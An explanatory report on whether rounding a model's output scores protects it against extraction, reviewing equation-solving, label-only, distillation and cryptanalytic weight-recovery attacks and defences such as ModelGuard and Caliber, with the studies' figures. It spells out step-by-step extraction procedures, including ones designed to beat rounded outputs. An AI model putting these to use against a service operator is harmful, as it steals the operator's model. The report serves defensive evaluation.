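Rounding to two significant digits changes the logarithm of a score by at most about 0.05, however small the score is. The worst case is a number like 0.00105, which becomes 0.0010 or 0.0011, a change of about 5%. Rounding to two decimals instead turns every score below 0.005 into 0.00, so the attacker learns only that the score was small.

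Rounding to significant digits hides more when a score is close to 1. At two significant digits, a score of 0.99612 becomes 1.0, and an attacker can't work out the odds from it. But if the interface also returns the other class's score, 0.0039, the attacker can use it to get log-odds of 5.543, compared with a true value of 5.548. Rounding to two significant digits is therefore a much weaker defence against extraction than rounding to two decimal places, especially when the model has many classes and most of its scores are small.

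### What happened when researchers tested rounding

Tramèr and colleagues reran their equation-solving attack on multiclass logistic regressions with scores rounded to between two and five decimals. Rounding to four or five decimals did not affect the copies' accuracy. At the time, BigML returned five decimals and Amazon returned 16 significant digits. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copies less accurate, but they were still far more accurate than copies made from the same number of queries using labels alone.

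The paper's text describes decimal places, but the caption of the chart with these results refers to significant digits. If the attackers had two significant digits, they had more information about unlikely classes than two decimals would give, and the test would understate the protection from rounding to two decimals. The attack also treated the rounded scores as exact. An attacker who used ranges or searched for the points where a digit changes would have made better copies, so in that respect the test overstates the protection.

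Rounding did more for decision trees, because it makes different leaves look alike. Leaves with scores of 0.91372 and 0.91418 are easy to tell apart at five decimals but not at two. The team tested six classification trees:

- For four of them, rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined the attack.
- For the other two, the attack worked as well as before until the scores had only two decimals. One of these trees predicts which of 51 classes a tax record belongs to, so the label alone may go a long way towards identifying the leaf.

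Rounding the confidence scores gave no protection to two regression trees, which predict a number, such as a medical charge, rather than a class. Each leaf predicted a different number, so the prediction identified the leaf. The operator could round the predictions too, but customers are paying for accurate predictions.

The results for trees come from one attack on a handful of models, and *TrEEStealer* (2026) notes that few researchers have studied decision tree extraction since. Some services also provide counterfactual explanations, which tell a customer what change to the input would have led to a different answer. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes an attack that reconstructs a tree from these explanations. They reveal the thresholds directly, so rounding the scores would not hinder the attack.

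An attack on a medical model suggests that rounding does not reliably protect deployed logistic regressions either. Anyone can query LORIS, a logistic regression that predicts whether a cancer patient will respond to immunotherapy, through a US government website that returns rounded probabilities. In *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026) still reconstructed usable coefficients from these probabilities and used them to work out which group of patients the model was trained on.

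Their test compared the true coefficients, which LORIS's developers had published, with the reconstructed ones. A separate classifier used each set to estimate the probability that each of six patient groups had been in the training data. For the group that had been used, it gave 1.0000 with the true coefficients and 0.9944 with the reconstructed ones. For a second group from the same original dataset, which the developers had held out for testing, it gave 0.0007 and 0.8138 respectively. Errors in the reconstruction therefore caused a false alarm for the second group, but the classifier could still identify the right one.

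### Returning labels only

An operator who finds rounding too weak can withhold the scores and return only the label. An interface with rounded scores normally returns the label as well, so the results for label-only access set an upper limit on the protection rounding can give.

Lowd and Meek had already shown in 2005 that an attacker can copy a linear classifier from its labels. The attacker moves an input along a line until the label changes, which gives a point on the boundary, and repeats this until there are enough points to work out the boundary. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) restates their result that the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the desired precision. The search works like the one for the point where a rounded score changes digit, except that the label changes at only one score, 0.5.

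A lender's model with a weight of 4 and a bias of −2 refuses exactly the same applicants as one with a weight of 2 and a bias of −1, but its scores are more extreme. An attacker who sees only labels can find the decision boundary but can't tell the two models apart.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a copy on a first batch of labelled queries, picks new inputs that the copy is least certain about, queries those and trains again. Averaged over their test models, the costs were as follows:

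| Target model | Queries with scores | Queries with labels only | Label-only result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression, retraining | 41 | 827 | Over 99% agreement |
| Two-class logistic regression, line search | 41 | 2,050 | Close to exact |
| Multiclass logistic regression | 260 | 26,000 | Over 99.9% agreement |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 | 99.16% agreement |

Withholding the scores multiplied the number of queries by 20 to 100, but at Amazon's price 26,000 queries would still have cost only $2.60, and the 65,000 for the largest multiclass model $6.50. The defence helps more if the operator also limits or monitors queries, because a customer who sends 26,000 strange inputs is easier to notice than one who sends 260.

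Later attacks need fewer queries. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, used algorithms designed to learn from as few labelled examples as possible. They copied a linear classifier with 64 features almost exactly in 900 queries, for nine cents. On a smaller medical dataset, their method took 400 queries, compared with 970 for Lowd and Meek's. Solving equations from exact scores would need 65 queries for the 64-feature model, so the attack using only labels took only about 14 times as many.

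The number of queries an attacker needs depends heavily on how they choose the inputs. In *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026), attackers sent random inputs to logistic regressions and trained copies on the labels. On six of seven datasets, the copies' error rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of queries, so halving it took about four times as many queries. With a well-chosen search, the same improvement takes only a few more queries per parameter.

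Chandrasekaran's team also copied decision trees from labels alone, which Tramèr and colleagues had not tried:

| Dataset | Queries with scores (2016 method) | Queries with labels only | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 18,323 | 244,188 | 81.2% | 80.2% |
| Happiness survey | 18,907 | 254,892 | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Iris flowers | 246 | 361 | 86.8% | 89.4% |
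| Steak survey | 5,205 | 1,334 | 52.1% | 73.1% |

On the two larger trees, extraction using the labels took about 13 times as many queries. The copies were about as accurate as the originals or better, but their predictions didn't necessarily match. The steak copy's test accuracy was 21 percentage points higher than its target's, so the two must have disagreed on at least 21% of the test inputs.

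Some operators might also add errors to the labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues simulated a service that gave the wrong label at random 40% of the time. Copying the 64-feature classifier then took 36,546 queries and cost $3.65. Errors that frequent would have made the service nearly useless to honest customers.

### What honest users lose

Customers who only need the label lose nothing, and those who use the scores as probabilities lose little on average. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the applicants it scores 0.7 go on to default. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (2026) proves that rounding scores to a grid raises the average calibration error by at most a small amount that depends on how fine the grid is. With two decimals, the increase is at most 0.005, the largest rounding error.

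The average hides the loss for rare events. An insurer might use a model to estimate the chance of a $1 million claim. A score of 0.004 means an expected cost of $4,000, but rounding to two decimals turns it into 0.00, which makes the expected cost zero. If one transaction in a thousand is fraudulent, a bank's fraud model would return 0.00 for nearly all transactions. Rounding to significant digits avoids this problem, since 0.004 stays 0.0040, but it also lets the attacker see the small scores.

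Customers who need to rank cases or set their own cut-offs lose information too. With two decimals there are only 101 possible scores. If a marketplace runs 100,000 photographs through the weapons classifier and has time to check only the 100 most suspicious, several hundred may share the top score of 1.00, and the output wouldn't help it choose among them. It also couldn't set a cut-off at 0.998 to reduce false alarms.

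Pareja Monturiol and colleagues measured something similar for models like LORIS. As a privacy defence, they sorted each model's probabilities into a few levels and built a new model from the result. They judged the new models by the AUC, the probability that a patient who responded to treatment gets a higher score than one who did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On the largest group of patients, the AUC fell from 0.74 for the original model to 0.71 for the new one with ten levels and 0.68 with two. On the smallest group, of 35 patients, it fell from 0.75 to 0.67 with ten levels and 0.62 with two. Building the new model caused some of the loss, but the gap between ten levels and two comes mostly from the coarser scores.

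Some customers process the scores further, for example by adding the log-odds of several models to combine them, or by correcting a model's probabilities for a population in which the event is more common. Both calculations need the logarithm of the score, which doesn't exist for 0.00. A customer could replace each zero with a small number, but would have to guess which one.

The operator therefore has to choose a precision low enough to hinder attackers but high enough that few customers notice the rounding. For logistic regression, there may be no such precision. Rounding to four or five decimals would satisfy almost every customer but did not slow the 2016 attack, while rounding to two causes trouble for anyone interested in rare events and still allows a good copy. Rounding works better for classification trees, where three decimals were enough to spoil most of the attacks and few customers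 would miss the fourth. These thresholds may not apply to an attacker who trains a copy on the model's answers instead of solving for its parameters, because that attack uses the scores differently.

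## Rounding against a copy trained on the model's answers

The rival firm can train its own network to give the same scores as the weapons classifier, instead of solving for the classifier's parameters. Researchers call this distillation, after a technique for transferring what a large network has learned to a smaller one. It works on networks far too large for the equation-solving attacks of 2016, and the rival doesn't need to know the target's design. In *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) surveyed more than 100 papers on model extraction and defences against it, and found that the vast majority of attacks train a substitute model. Attackers can also distil a language model from the text it writes, without seeing any scores.

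### What the copy learns from each answer

The basic attack has three steps:

1. Collect inputs of roughly the right kind. They need no labels and needn't come from the target model's training data.
2. Send each one to the target model and save the scores.
3. Train the copy to minimise −Σ *y*ₖ ln *q*ₖ, averaged over the inputs, where *y*ₖ is the target's score for class *k* and *q*ₖ is the copy's.

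This is the usual cross-entropy loss, with the target's scores in place of correct labels. It is smallest when the copy's scores equal the target's.

A copy learns more from full scores than from labels. Suppose the rival sends the pistol photograph and then a photograph of a pistol in bright plastic, which gets 0.48 for firearm, 0.02 for knife, 0.47 for toy and 0.03 for anything else. The label is "firearm" both times, but the scores show that the second photograph is almost on the boundary with "toy". Scores also help when the rival's photographs have little to do with the target's classes. The label for a photograph of a hairdryer shows only which class it resembles most, while the scores show how much it resembles each one.

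Most of this information survives rounding because of the way training uses the scores. Each training step pushes the copy's logit for class *k* up or down in proportion to *y*ₖ − *q*ₖ, the gap between the two scores. Suppose a half-trained copy gives the pistol 0.60 for firearm, 0.20 for knife, 0.15 for toy and 0.05 for anything else. The push on each logit depends on what the interface returned:

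| Interface returns | Firearm | Knife | Toy | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight decimals | +0.314 | −0.148 | −0.122 | −0.044 |
| One decimal | +0.300 | −0.100 | −0.150 | −0.050 |
| Label only | +0.400 | −0.200 | −0.150 | −0.050 |

Rounding to one decimal changes each score the copy trains on by at most 0.05. An attacker who solves equations needs the logarithm of each score, so they cannot use a score of 0.00, but a copy can easily be trained towards it. Much of the rounding error also cancels out over many thousands of photographs.

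Rounding errors cancel less well when a model has many classes, because more of its scores fall below 0.05 and become 0.0. A classifier that scores 200 classes equally gives each 0.005, and after rounding it returns 200 zeros.

### Tests on four image classifiers

Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *ModelGuard*, measured how much rounding to one decimal hinders distillation. They trained four target models, on Caltech256 (photographs of objects in 256 categories), CUB200 (200 species of bird), CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10. The attacker queried each target with 50,000 photographs from a different collection, either ImageNet or a reduced version of it, and trained a copy with the same architecture as the target. Both networks started from parameters already trained on ImageNet. The team tried seven ways of training the copy and recorded the accuracy of the best one on the target's own test images:

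| Dataset | Target model | Copy, all scores | Copy, one decimal | Copy, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 85.7% | 83.0% | 81.8% | 75.8% |
| CUB200 | 82.2% | 71.3% | 66.3% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 66.0% | 64.8% | 61.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 87.9% | 87.4% | 86.2% |

Rounding lowered the copy's accuracy by about one percentage point or less on three datasets and by five points on CUB200. On every dataset, this was less than a third of the drop from withholding the scores. Fidelity followed the same pattern. On CUB200, the best copy agreed with the target on 79.7% of test images when trained on all scores, 72.5% with scores rounded to one decimal and 57.6% with labels only.

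CUB200 probably stands out because it has many similar classes and most of the attacker's photographs don't show birds, so the small scores carry a lot of the information. On CIFAR-10, with ten quite distinct classes, even an attacker who sees only the labels gets a good copy.

The label-only column slightly overstates the attacker's success, because the best label-only copies came from a method that queries three cropped or flipped versions of each photograph and averages the answers. With one label per photograph, the CUB200 copy reached only 49.1%. The team kept the number of photographs fixed, so their results don't show how many more queries would make up for rounding.

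### Undoing the rounding

The one-decimal column includes the effect of a recovery step. An attacker who knows that the interface rounds can work out which sets of scores would round to the ones it returned, and train on the average of those sets. If the attacker knows how likely each set is, the average weighted by likelihood has the smallest expected squared error of any guess.

At one decimal, the pistol's scores become 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 and 0.0. The true scores for "toy" and "anything else" must each lie between 0 and 0.05, the other two must lie within 0.05 of their rounded values, and all four must add up to 1. If every combination that fits is equally likely, the average is 0.879, 0.079, 0.021 and 0.021. Using these averages instead of the rounded scores reduces the Euclidean distance to the true scores from 0.058 to 0.047. Most of the improvement comes from adjusting the knife score and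 restoring some of the probability that rounding removed from the smallest classes.

Tang and colleagues used a lookup table to estimate the original scores from the rounded ones. They generated a million sets of scores, rounded each one, and averaged the sets whose rounded version matched the model's answer. Training the copy on these averages instead of the rounded scores raised its accuracy from 79.5% to 81.8% on Caltech256 and from 63.3% to 66.3% on CUB200.

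A real attacker would probably gain less, because the team generated the sets in the table from the neighbourhood of the true scores, which an attacker wouldn't have. They also tried a recovery method that doesn't need the true scores, in which the attacker builds small models, rounds their scores and trains a network to reverse the rounding. It made the copies worse than no recovery, at 75.2% on Caltech256 and 46.1% on CUB200. But an attacker who trains on the rounded scores already gets most of the accuracy that unrounded scores would give.

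Rounding worked better against an attacker who had only 1,000 photographs and made the rest by altering those. The lookup table reduced the accuracy of that attacker's copy from 63.2% to 54.8% for the Caltech256 model and from 28.5% to 15.6% for the CUB200 model. These copies were poor even with exact scores, so few attackers who could find more photographs would choose this method.

### Tests on commercial services

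Liang, Li and Pang (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, attacked services that identify the emotion on a face. Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ returned exact scores for each emotion, while Google returned one of five descriptions, from "very unlikely" to "very likely". To find out whether Google's approach helps, the team sorted the scores from Amazon and Face++ into bands and replaced each score with the middle of its band. Anything from 0.5 up to 0.7 became 0.6, for example, which is coarser than rounding to one decimal. They then trained copies on four collections of face photographs, using between about 3,000 and 27,000 queries:

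| Photographs | Amazon, fidelity with exact scores | Change with bands | Face++, fidelity with exact scores | Change with bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF | 77.8% | −1.54 | 73.6% | +0.43 |
| RAFDB | 63.5% | −2.76 | 66.8% | −0.76 |
| EXPW | 71.1% | −1.98 | 68.4% | +0.31 |
| FER+ | 63.2% | −0.45 | 64.3% | −0.98 |

The bands cut fidelity by an average of 1.68 percentage points for Amazon. Results for Face++ were mixed, with an average drop of 0.25 points. The attacker's choice of training algorithm mattered more. Against Amazon on the RAFDB photographs, fidelity was 56.1% with plain stochastic gradient descent and 64.0% with Adam, a common alternative.

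These attacks were fairly weak even with exact scores: the copies disagreed with the services on a fifth to two-fifths of the photographs. A stronger attack might make more use of precise scores, so rounding them into bands might weaken it more. Liang and colleagues compared recorded answers from several services between 2020 and 2022 and saw no clear sign that any provider had strengthened its defences against extraction.

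### Copying a model without any photographs

An attacker with no suitable photographs can generate the queries. Yuan, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *ES Attack*, started with images of random noise and repeated this cycle:

1. Query the target model with the current images and train the copy on the scores.
2. Pick random sets of scores, and adjust new images until the copy gives those scores.
3. Use the new images as the next queries.

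The resulting images are unrecognisable to people, but they cover more and more of the kinds of input that the target separates into classes. The team tested the attack with exact scores, with scores rounded to two decimals, and with an interface that returns only the top class and its score. In the last case the attacker shares the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

| Dataset | Target model | Copy, exact scores | Copy, two decimals | Copy, top score only |
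|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95.9% | 93.2% | 92.6% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 80.8% | 80.3% | 69.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 95.4% |
| Handwritten Japanese characters | 95.7% | 90.4% | 90.0% | 91.1% |

Rounding to two decimals made no clear difference. The copy of the digit model even improved by nearly five points, which suggests that rounding affects the results less than variation between runs does.

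On the two handwriting datasets, Yuan and colleagues tested every precision from five decimals to none. Rounding to between two and five decimals had no effect on the attack. Rounding to one decimal weakened it, and rounding to zero decimals weakened it further, but the copies were still more than 80% accurate. With zero decimals, a class gets 1 if its score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the plastic pistol from the earlier example would get four zeros. Handwritten characters are easy to classify and most of them get one score close to 1, so rounding hurts the attacker less than it does on harder images.

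Yuan and colleagues estimate that the attack with synthetic images takes about 120 million queries for each of the simpler datasets, at a cost of $30,000, and 750 million for CIFAR-10, at $187,500. In tests by Tang and colleagues, an attacker got a better copy of a CIFAR-10 model from 50,000 real photographs. An operator could stop the synthetic-image attack by limiting queries, however precise the scores its interface returns.

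These results date from 2020 to 2024 and come mostly from older image classifiers. *Caliber*, from August 2026, contains a newer comparison on CIFAR-100. The attacker had 25,000 photographs from the dataset used to train the target model, but not the ones it was trained on. A copy trained on the target's exact scores reached 60.5%, and the paper gives the same figure as the ceiling for a copy trained on unaltered labels. If labels alone are enough, rounding can't protect the model. How much an attacker needs the scores therefore seems to depend on how closely the queries match the target's training data.

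### Returning a stored answer instead of the true one

Rounding treats every score separately, which leaves a very large number of possible answers. Tang and colleagues designed a defence, ModelGuard-S, that gives many different inputs exactly the same answer:

1. The service keeps a list of stored sets of scores for each class.
2. When a query arrives, it computes the true scores and goes to the list for the top class.
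3. It returns the first stored set whose total difference from the true scores is within a fixed limit.
4. If no stored set is close enough, it adds the true scores to the end of the list and returns those.

The distortion is the sum of the absolute changes to all the scores, and it can't exceed 2. The label never changes because each class has its own list.

The service returns the first set that is close enough, rather than the closest, so that the same photograph always gets the same answer. If it returned the closest, the answer could change as the list grew, and an attacker could learn more by asking again. The team tested that version by sending 50,000 photographs twice. More than 2,000 answers changed on each of three datasets, and averaging the two answers for those photographs cut the attacker's error by about a third.

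The team compared ModelGuard-S with rounding and with two defences that alter the scores to mislead a copy. MAD chooses changes that push the copy's training in the wrong direction. ModelGuard-W, another of the team's designs, chooses the most harmful change it can on the assumption that the attacker takes the scores at face value. On CUB200 the copies' accuracy was as follows:

| Defence | Copy trained directly on the answers | Best copy from any attack | Largest distortion |
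|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 71.3% | 0 |
| One decimal | 63.3% | 66.3% | 1.00 |
| MAD | 49.9% | 71.2% | 1.00 |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 67.7% | 1.00 |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 55.6% | 1.00 |
| Label only | 49.1% | 53.3% | 1.99 |

The lookup table undid most of ModelGuard-W's effect, which was by far the largest in the first column, and nearly all of MAD's. Anyone who can reproduce the alteration can largely reverse it if different scores lead to different answers. ModelGuard-S holds up because thousands of inputs share one answer, so the attacker can recover only the average of their original scores. On the other three datasets, ModelGuard-S left the attacker with a slightly worse copy than labels alone did.

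ModelGuard-S harms honest customers much more than rounding does. With a distortion limit of 1.0, the pistol's scores could come back as 0.42, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.08, and a customer would think the classifier had rated a firearm and a knife almost equally likely. Rounding can also reach a distortion of 1.00, but only in cases such as when every score becomes zero, and it never moves any score by more than 0.05. On CIFAR-10, rounding's largest distortion was 0.43.

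Altered scores can still help a customer tell ordinary photographs from ones unlike anything in the training data. Tang and colleagues measured the chance that an ordinary photograph gets a higher top score than an unfamiliar one, which is 50% if the scores are useless. It stayed at 80% or more with a limit of up to 0.75, and in most cases at 70% or more with a limit of up to 1.5. Customers who receive only labels can't make this check.

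The rival can still train a usable copy against even the strongest of these defences. The best copy made against ModelGuard-S on Caltech256 was 75.2% accurate, about eight points below the best copy of an undefended model.

### Noise on the logits

An operator could alter scores more heavily for customers it already suspects. Caliber adds independent, normally distributed noise to each logit before the softmax. Suspicious accounts get the noisy scores, while everyone else gets exact ones. The operator can therefore act on weaker evidence than it would need to close an account.

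The same amount of noise can greatly reduce one model's accuracy and hardly affect another's, because the size of the logits differs between models. Caliber therefore measures the noise relative to the typical gap between a model's top two logits. It then fits a curve relating noise to accuracy and uses it to find the noise for any accuracy the operator chooses. Over 25 combinations of image model and dataset, the resulting accuracy was within 1.1% of the chosen figure on average.

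In the main test, the target model was 64.0% accurate on CIFAR-100. The developers set the noise to keep about three-quarters of that accuracy, and the answers the attacker received were 47.2% accurate. Copies with three different architectures reached about 60% when trained on exact scores and between 49.3% and 51.5% when trained on the noisy answers. The copies trained on noisy answers were more accurate than those answers because training averages out part of the noise across photographs.

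Attackers can remove more of the noise by sending each photograph several times and averaging the logits. Averaging *M* answers divides the variance of the noise by *M*, and the developers proved that no other way of combining the answers has a smaller worst-case error. In a separate training run, averaging had this effect on the copy:

| Queries per photograph | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
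| Copy's accuracy | 50.0% | 54.3% | 56.9% | 59.2% | 60.4% |

With 16 queries per photograph, the copy was almost as good as one made without any defence, but the attacker had to send 400,000 queries instead of 25,000. Rounding does not raise the number of queries in this way, because a copy trained on one rounded answer per photograph is already nearly as good as one made without any defence.

The operator can stop an attacker from averaging out the noise through simple repetition by making the noise depend only on the input, so that the same photograph always gets the same noise. With this change, sending each photograph 16 times left the copy at 50.3%. But the attacker can instead send 16 slightly different crops of each photograph. Each crop should get nearly the same true logits with different noise, so averaging works again. The developers acknowledge this and recommend combining Caliber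 with query limits.

Unlike rounding, Caliber also gives wrong labels. A customer the operator flags by mistake loses a quarter of the model's accuracy at this setting until someone corrects the mistake. An attacker who spreads queries over many accounts and avoids suspicion gets exact scores.

### Noise near the decision boundary

Some operators return only labels, and their attackers often look for the boundary between two classes. Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, proposed giving unreliable labels there and correct ones everywhere else. When a query arrives, the service changes each feature up and then down by a fixed amount and checks whether the label changes. If it does, the query is close to the boundary, and the service returns the true label only with probability

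1/2 + √(*e*^(2ρ) − 1) / (2 + 2*e*^ρ),

and otherwise returns the label on the other side. Here ρ is a privacy parameter, which Zheng and colleagues write as ε, and smaller values mean more noise. With ρ at 0.01, the service gives the true label 53.5% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. With ρ at 0.64, it does so 77.8% of the time. It stores each answer, so that an attacker can't find the true label by asking repeatedly.

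Zheng, Ye and colleagues tested the method with ρ at 0.01 in a longer version of the work, *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*. They attacked logistic regressions and networks of 20 hidden neurons with the line search that Tramèr's team had used in 2016. The defence lowered the copies' fidelity by up to 12%, and more queries did not restore it. In most cases, over 80% of ordinary test queries still got the true label. On one logistic regression, the boundary method lowered the copy's fidelity by 5% to 7% more than flipping labels at random everywhere did.

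The defence did much less against distillation. Zheng and colleagues attacked convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, using ImageNet photographs as queries. When the attacker picked photographs at random, the defence lowered fidelity by only 1.5%, because few ordinary photographs lie close to a boundary. When the attacker picked those that seemed closest to a boundary, fidelity fell by 4% for the digit model and 2.7% for the CIFAR-10 model. They add that their check for nearby boundaries may be unreliable on images, which have thousands of features, and that the method can't protect an interface that returns scores.

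The wrong answers also go to the customers with the closest cases. If the lender from the earlier example used this defence, an applicant just inside the limit would be refused almost half the time, and one just outside it would get the loan almost as often.

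## Rounding against exact recovery of a neural network's weights

A copy trained on a model's answers only approximates the model, and some attackers want the weights themselves. The equation-solving attack of 2016 could work these out directly only for simpler models such as logistic regressions. Since 2020, cryptographers have recovered the weights of small networks almost exactly by treating the network as a cipher and its weights as the secret key. This method, called cryptanalytic extraction, relies on the last digits of the output, so rounding ought to stop it.

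### Flat pieces and the edges between them

Most of these attacks target ReLU networks. Each neuron in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. A neuron is "off" when its sum is negative and "on" when it is positive. A network with two inputs and two neurons might compute

*f* = 3·max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ − 1) − max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 4).

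When *x*₂ stays at 0 and *x*₁ rises from 0, both neurons are off at first, so the output stays at 0. At *x*₁ = 0.5 the first neuron turns on, and the output then rises by 6 for each unit of *x*₁. At *x*₁ = 4 the second neuron turns on, and the slope drops to 5. The graph is straight between these points. Plotted over both inputs, it forms flat pieces that meet at edges, like a folded sheet of paper. Each edge marks the inputs where one neuron switches on or off.

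Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed how to read a neuron's weights from its edge. For the first neuron in the example, the attack goes like this:

1. Move along a line through the inputs and close in on a point where the slope changes. Here that is *x*₁ = 0.5, *x*₂ = 0.
2. Step a small distance *h* to either side along *x*₁, add the two outputs, and subtract twice the output at the edge. On a flat piece the result would be zero. Here it is 6*h*, which comes entirely from the neuron that switched.
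3. Do the same along *x*₂. The result is 3*h*, so the first weight is twice the size of the second.
4. Change both inputs by *h* at once. The result is 3*h*. If the weights had the same sign, their effects would have added up to 9*h*, so the signs are opposite.
5. The neuron's sum is zero at the edge, which gives the bias. With weights of 2 and −1, it is −1.

The attack finds only the relative sizes of a neuron's weights, which is enough for a functionally equivalent copy as long as their overall sign is right. Weights of −2 and 1 with a bias of 1 put the edge in the same place as weights of 2 and −1 with a bias of −1, but the neuron is on for the opposite side. To find the sign, the attacker nudges the neuron's sum up and then down without affecting the other neurons. The neuron is off in the direction that leaves the output unchanged.

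In a deeper network, first-layer neurons have straight edges, but a later neuron's edge bends wherever it crosses one from an earlier layer. The attacker first treats every edge as if it belonged to the first layer and calculates weights from different points on it. Points on a first-layer edge all give the same weights, while points on deeper edges give inconsistent results, which the attacker discards. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can compute its output for any input and repeat the process on the second.

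Carlini and his co-authors recovered networks of these sizes (80-40-20-1 means 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons, and one output):

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Limit on the copy's output error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

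Recovering the largest network in the 2020 attack took under an hour, and the queries would have cost about $300 at Amazon's 2016 price. When a layer is wider than the one before it, the small input changes that determine the signs of its neurons' weights may not exist. The 2020 attack then had to try every combination of signs, about 10¹⁹ for a layer of 64 neurons. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed this obstacle with a method whose running time grows only as a power of the network's size.

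### Why the attack needs so many digits

The steps have to be small, because a longer one might cross a second neuron's edge and mix up the two neurons. With *h* at one millionth, the result in step 2 is only 0.000006. If the interface rounds its output to two decimals, the three outputs are almost always identical and the attacker can't detect the edge.

Rounding to nine decimals can distort the result by at most 0.03%. Even that can be too much, because errors grow from layer to layer. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer's weights became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could make recovery of the third fail completely. They added a correction step in which they use the copy to predict where an edge should be, query the target model nearby to find where it is, and solve for the weights again. This cut the relative error from about 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

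Carlini and colleagues assumed that the model computes in 64-bit arithmetic and returns its raw output, the logit. An attacker who receives a confidence score must first convert it to log-odds, which magnifies any rounding error, as with the lender's model. Carlini and colleagues expected that adding noise or returning only labels would easily break their attack.

### The MIT experiment with rounding

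In a 2026 MIT course report, *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested rounding against the 2020 attack and one of their own. They rounded each output to the nearest multiple of 2¹⁻ᴺ, where *N* is the number of bits, and kept the network itself in 64-bit arithmetic. The rounding step is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at 32 bits, or roughly nine decimals, and 0.008 at 8 bits, or close to two decimals.

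Noman and his co-authors ran the original attack on three small networks, with three random seeds each. It succeeded in 8 of 9 runs at 64 bits and in none at 32 bits or below. At 32 bits, rounding changed the outputs by about one part in 10¹⁰ on average, so the defence seemed to have no drawback. Hardly any customer would notice that change, but it is far larger than the noise of 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits. Noman and his co-authors describe it as smaller.

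Rounding the weights instead of the outputs protected the network much less. The attack kept working until the weights were rounded to only about 8 bits, because a network with slightly altered weights is still made up of linear pieces.

The three students then designed an attack for a rounded interface. It takes large steps instead of small ones. In the example, the output rises with a slope of 6 around *x*₁ = 1, so a step of 0.1 in each direction changes it by 1.2. Rounding to two decimals can distort that difference by at most 0.01, which puts the slope between 5.95 and 6.05. The full attack has five steps:

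1. From a random point, take equal steps forward and back, and count how many multiples of the rounding unit the output moves through.
2. If the count is below 64, quadruple the distance. A count of 64 keeps the error in the slope to about 1.5%.
3. Check that the output in the middle lies halfway between the outputs at the two ends. If it doesn't, the steps have crossed an edge, so halve the distance. Discard any point where the output can't move through at least four multiples.
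4. Measure the slopes along every input at many points on random lines. Where they differ between neighbouring points, a neuron has switched, and the difference is proportional to its weights.
5. Group the differences that point the same way and take the median of each group as one neuron's weights. Settle the signs by trying combinations, then fit the last layer.

| Bits | Average change to the output | Original attack | New attack, 20-10-1 | New attack, 40-20-1 |
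|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Almost none | 8 of 9 | not tested | not tested |
| 32 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 24 | not given | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 20 | not given | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 18 | not given | not tested | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 16 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 8 | 10⁻³ | 0 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

At 18 bits and above, the new attack succeeded in 23 of 24 runs. But Noman and colleagues counted a run as a success if the copy's average error was less than half the average size of the output, which is a low bar. The best copies had errors of about 10⁻⁴ at 32 bits, far larger than those of the 2020 attack on unrounded outputs. On a wider network, 80-40-1, a single run at each precision gave an error of 12% at 32 bits and 35% at 18 bits. Those runs took 7.7 and 12.2 million queries, while the 2020 attack needed about 370,000 for a slightly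 larger network. Rounding therefore made the copies less accurate and increased the number of queries needed, even where the attack succeeded.

Noman and colleagues are inconsistent about how much rounding is safe. Their abstract gives 18 bits or fewer, although the attack succeeded in five of six runs at 18 bits. Elsewhere they give 16 bits, where one run in six still succeeded. They also call 8 bits safe, but their preliminary test on a network with two hidden layers (10-15-15-1) casts doubt on that. The copy's error was 11.7% at 32 bits, 12.2% at 16 and 11.4% at 8, and the attack failed only at 4 bits. This was a single run, and the error hardly changed between 32 and 8 bits, so something other than rounding probably limited the copy's accuracy. Still, rounding to two decimals can't count as a proven defence until someone repeats the test on more networks.

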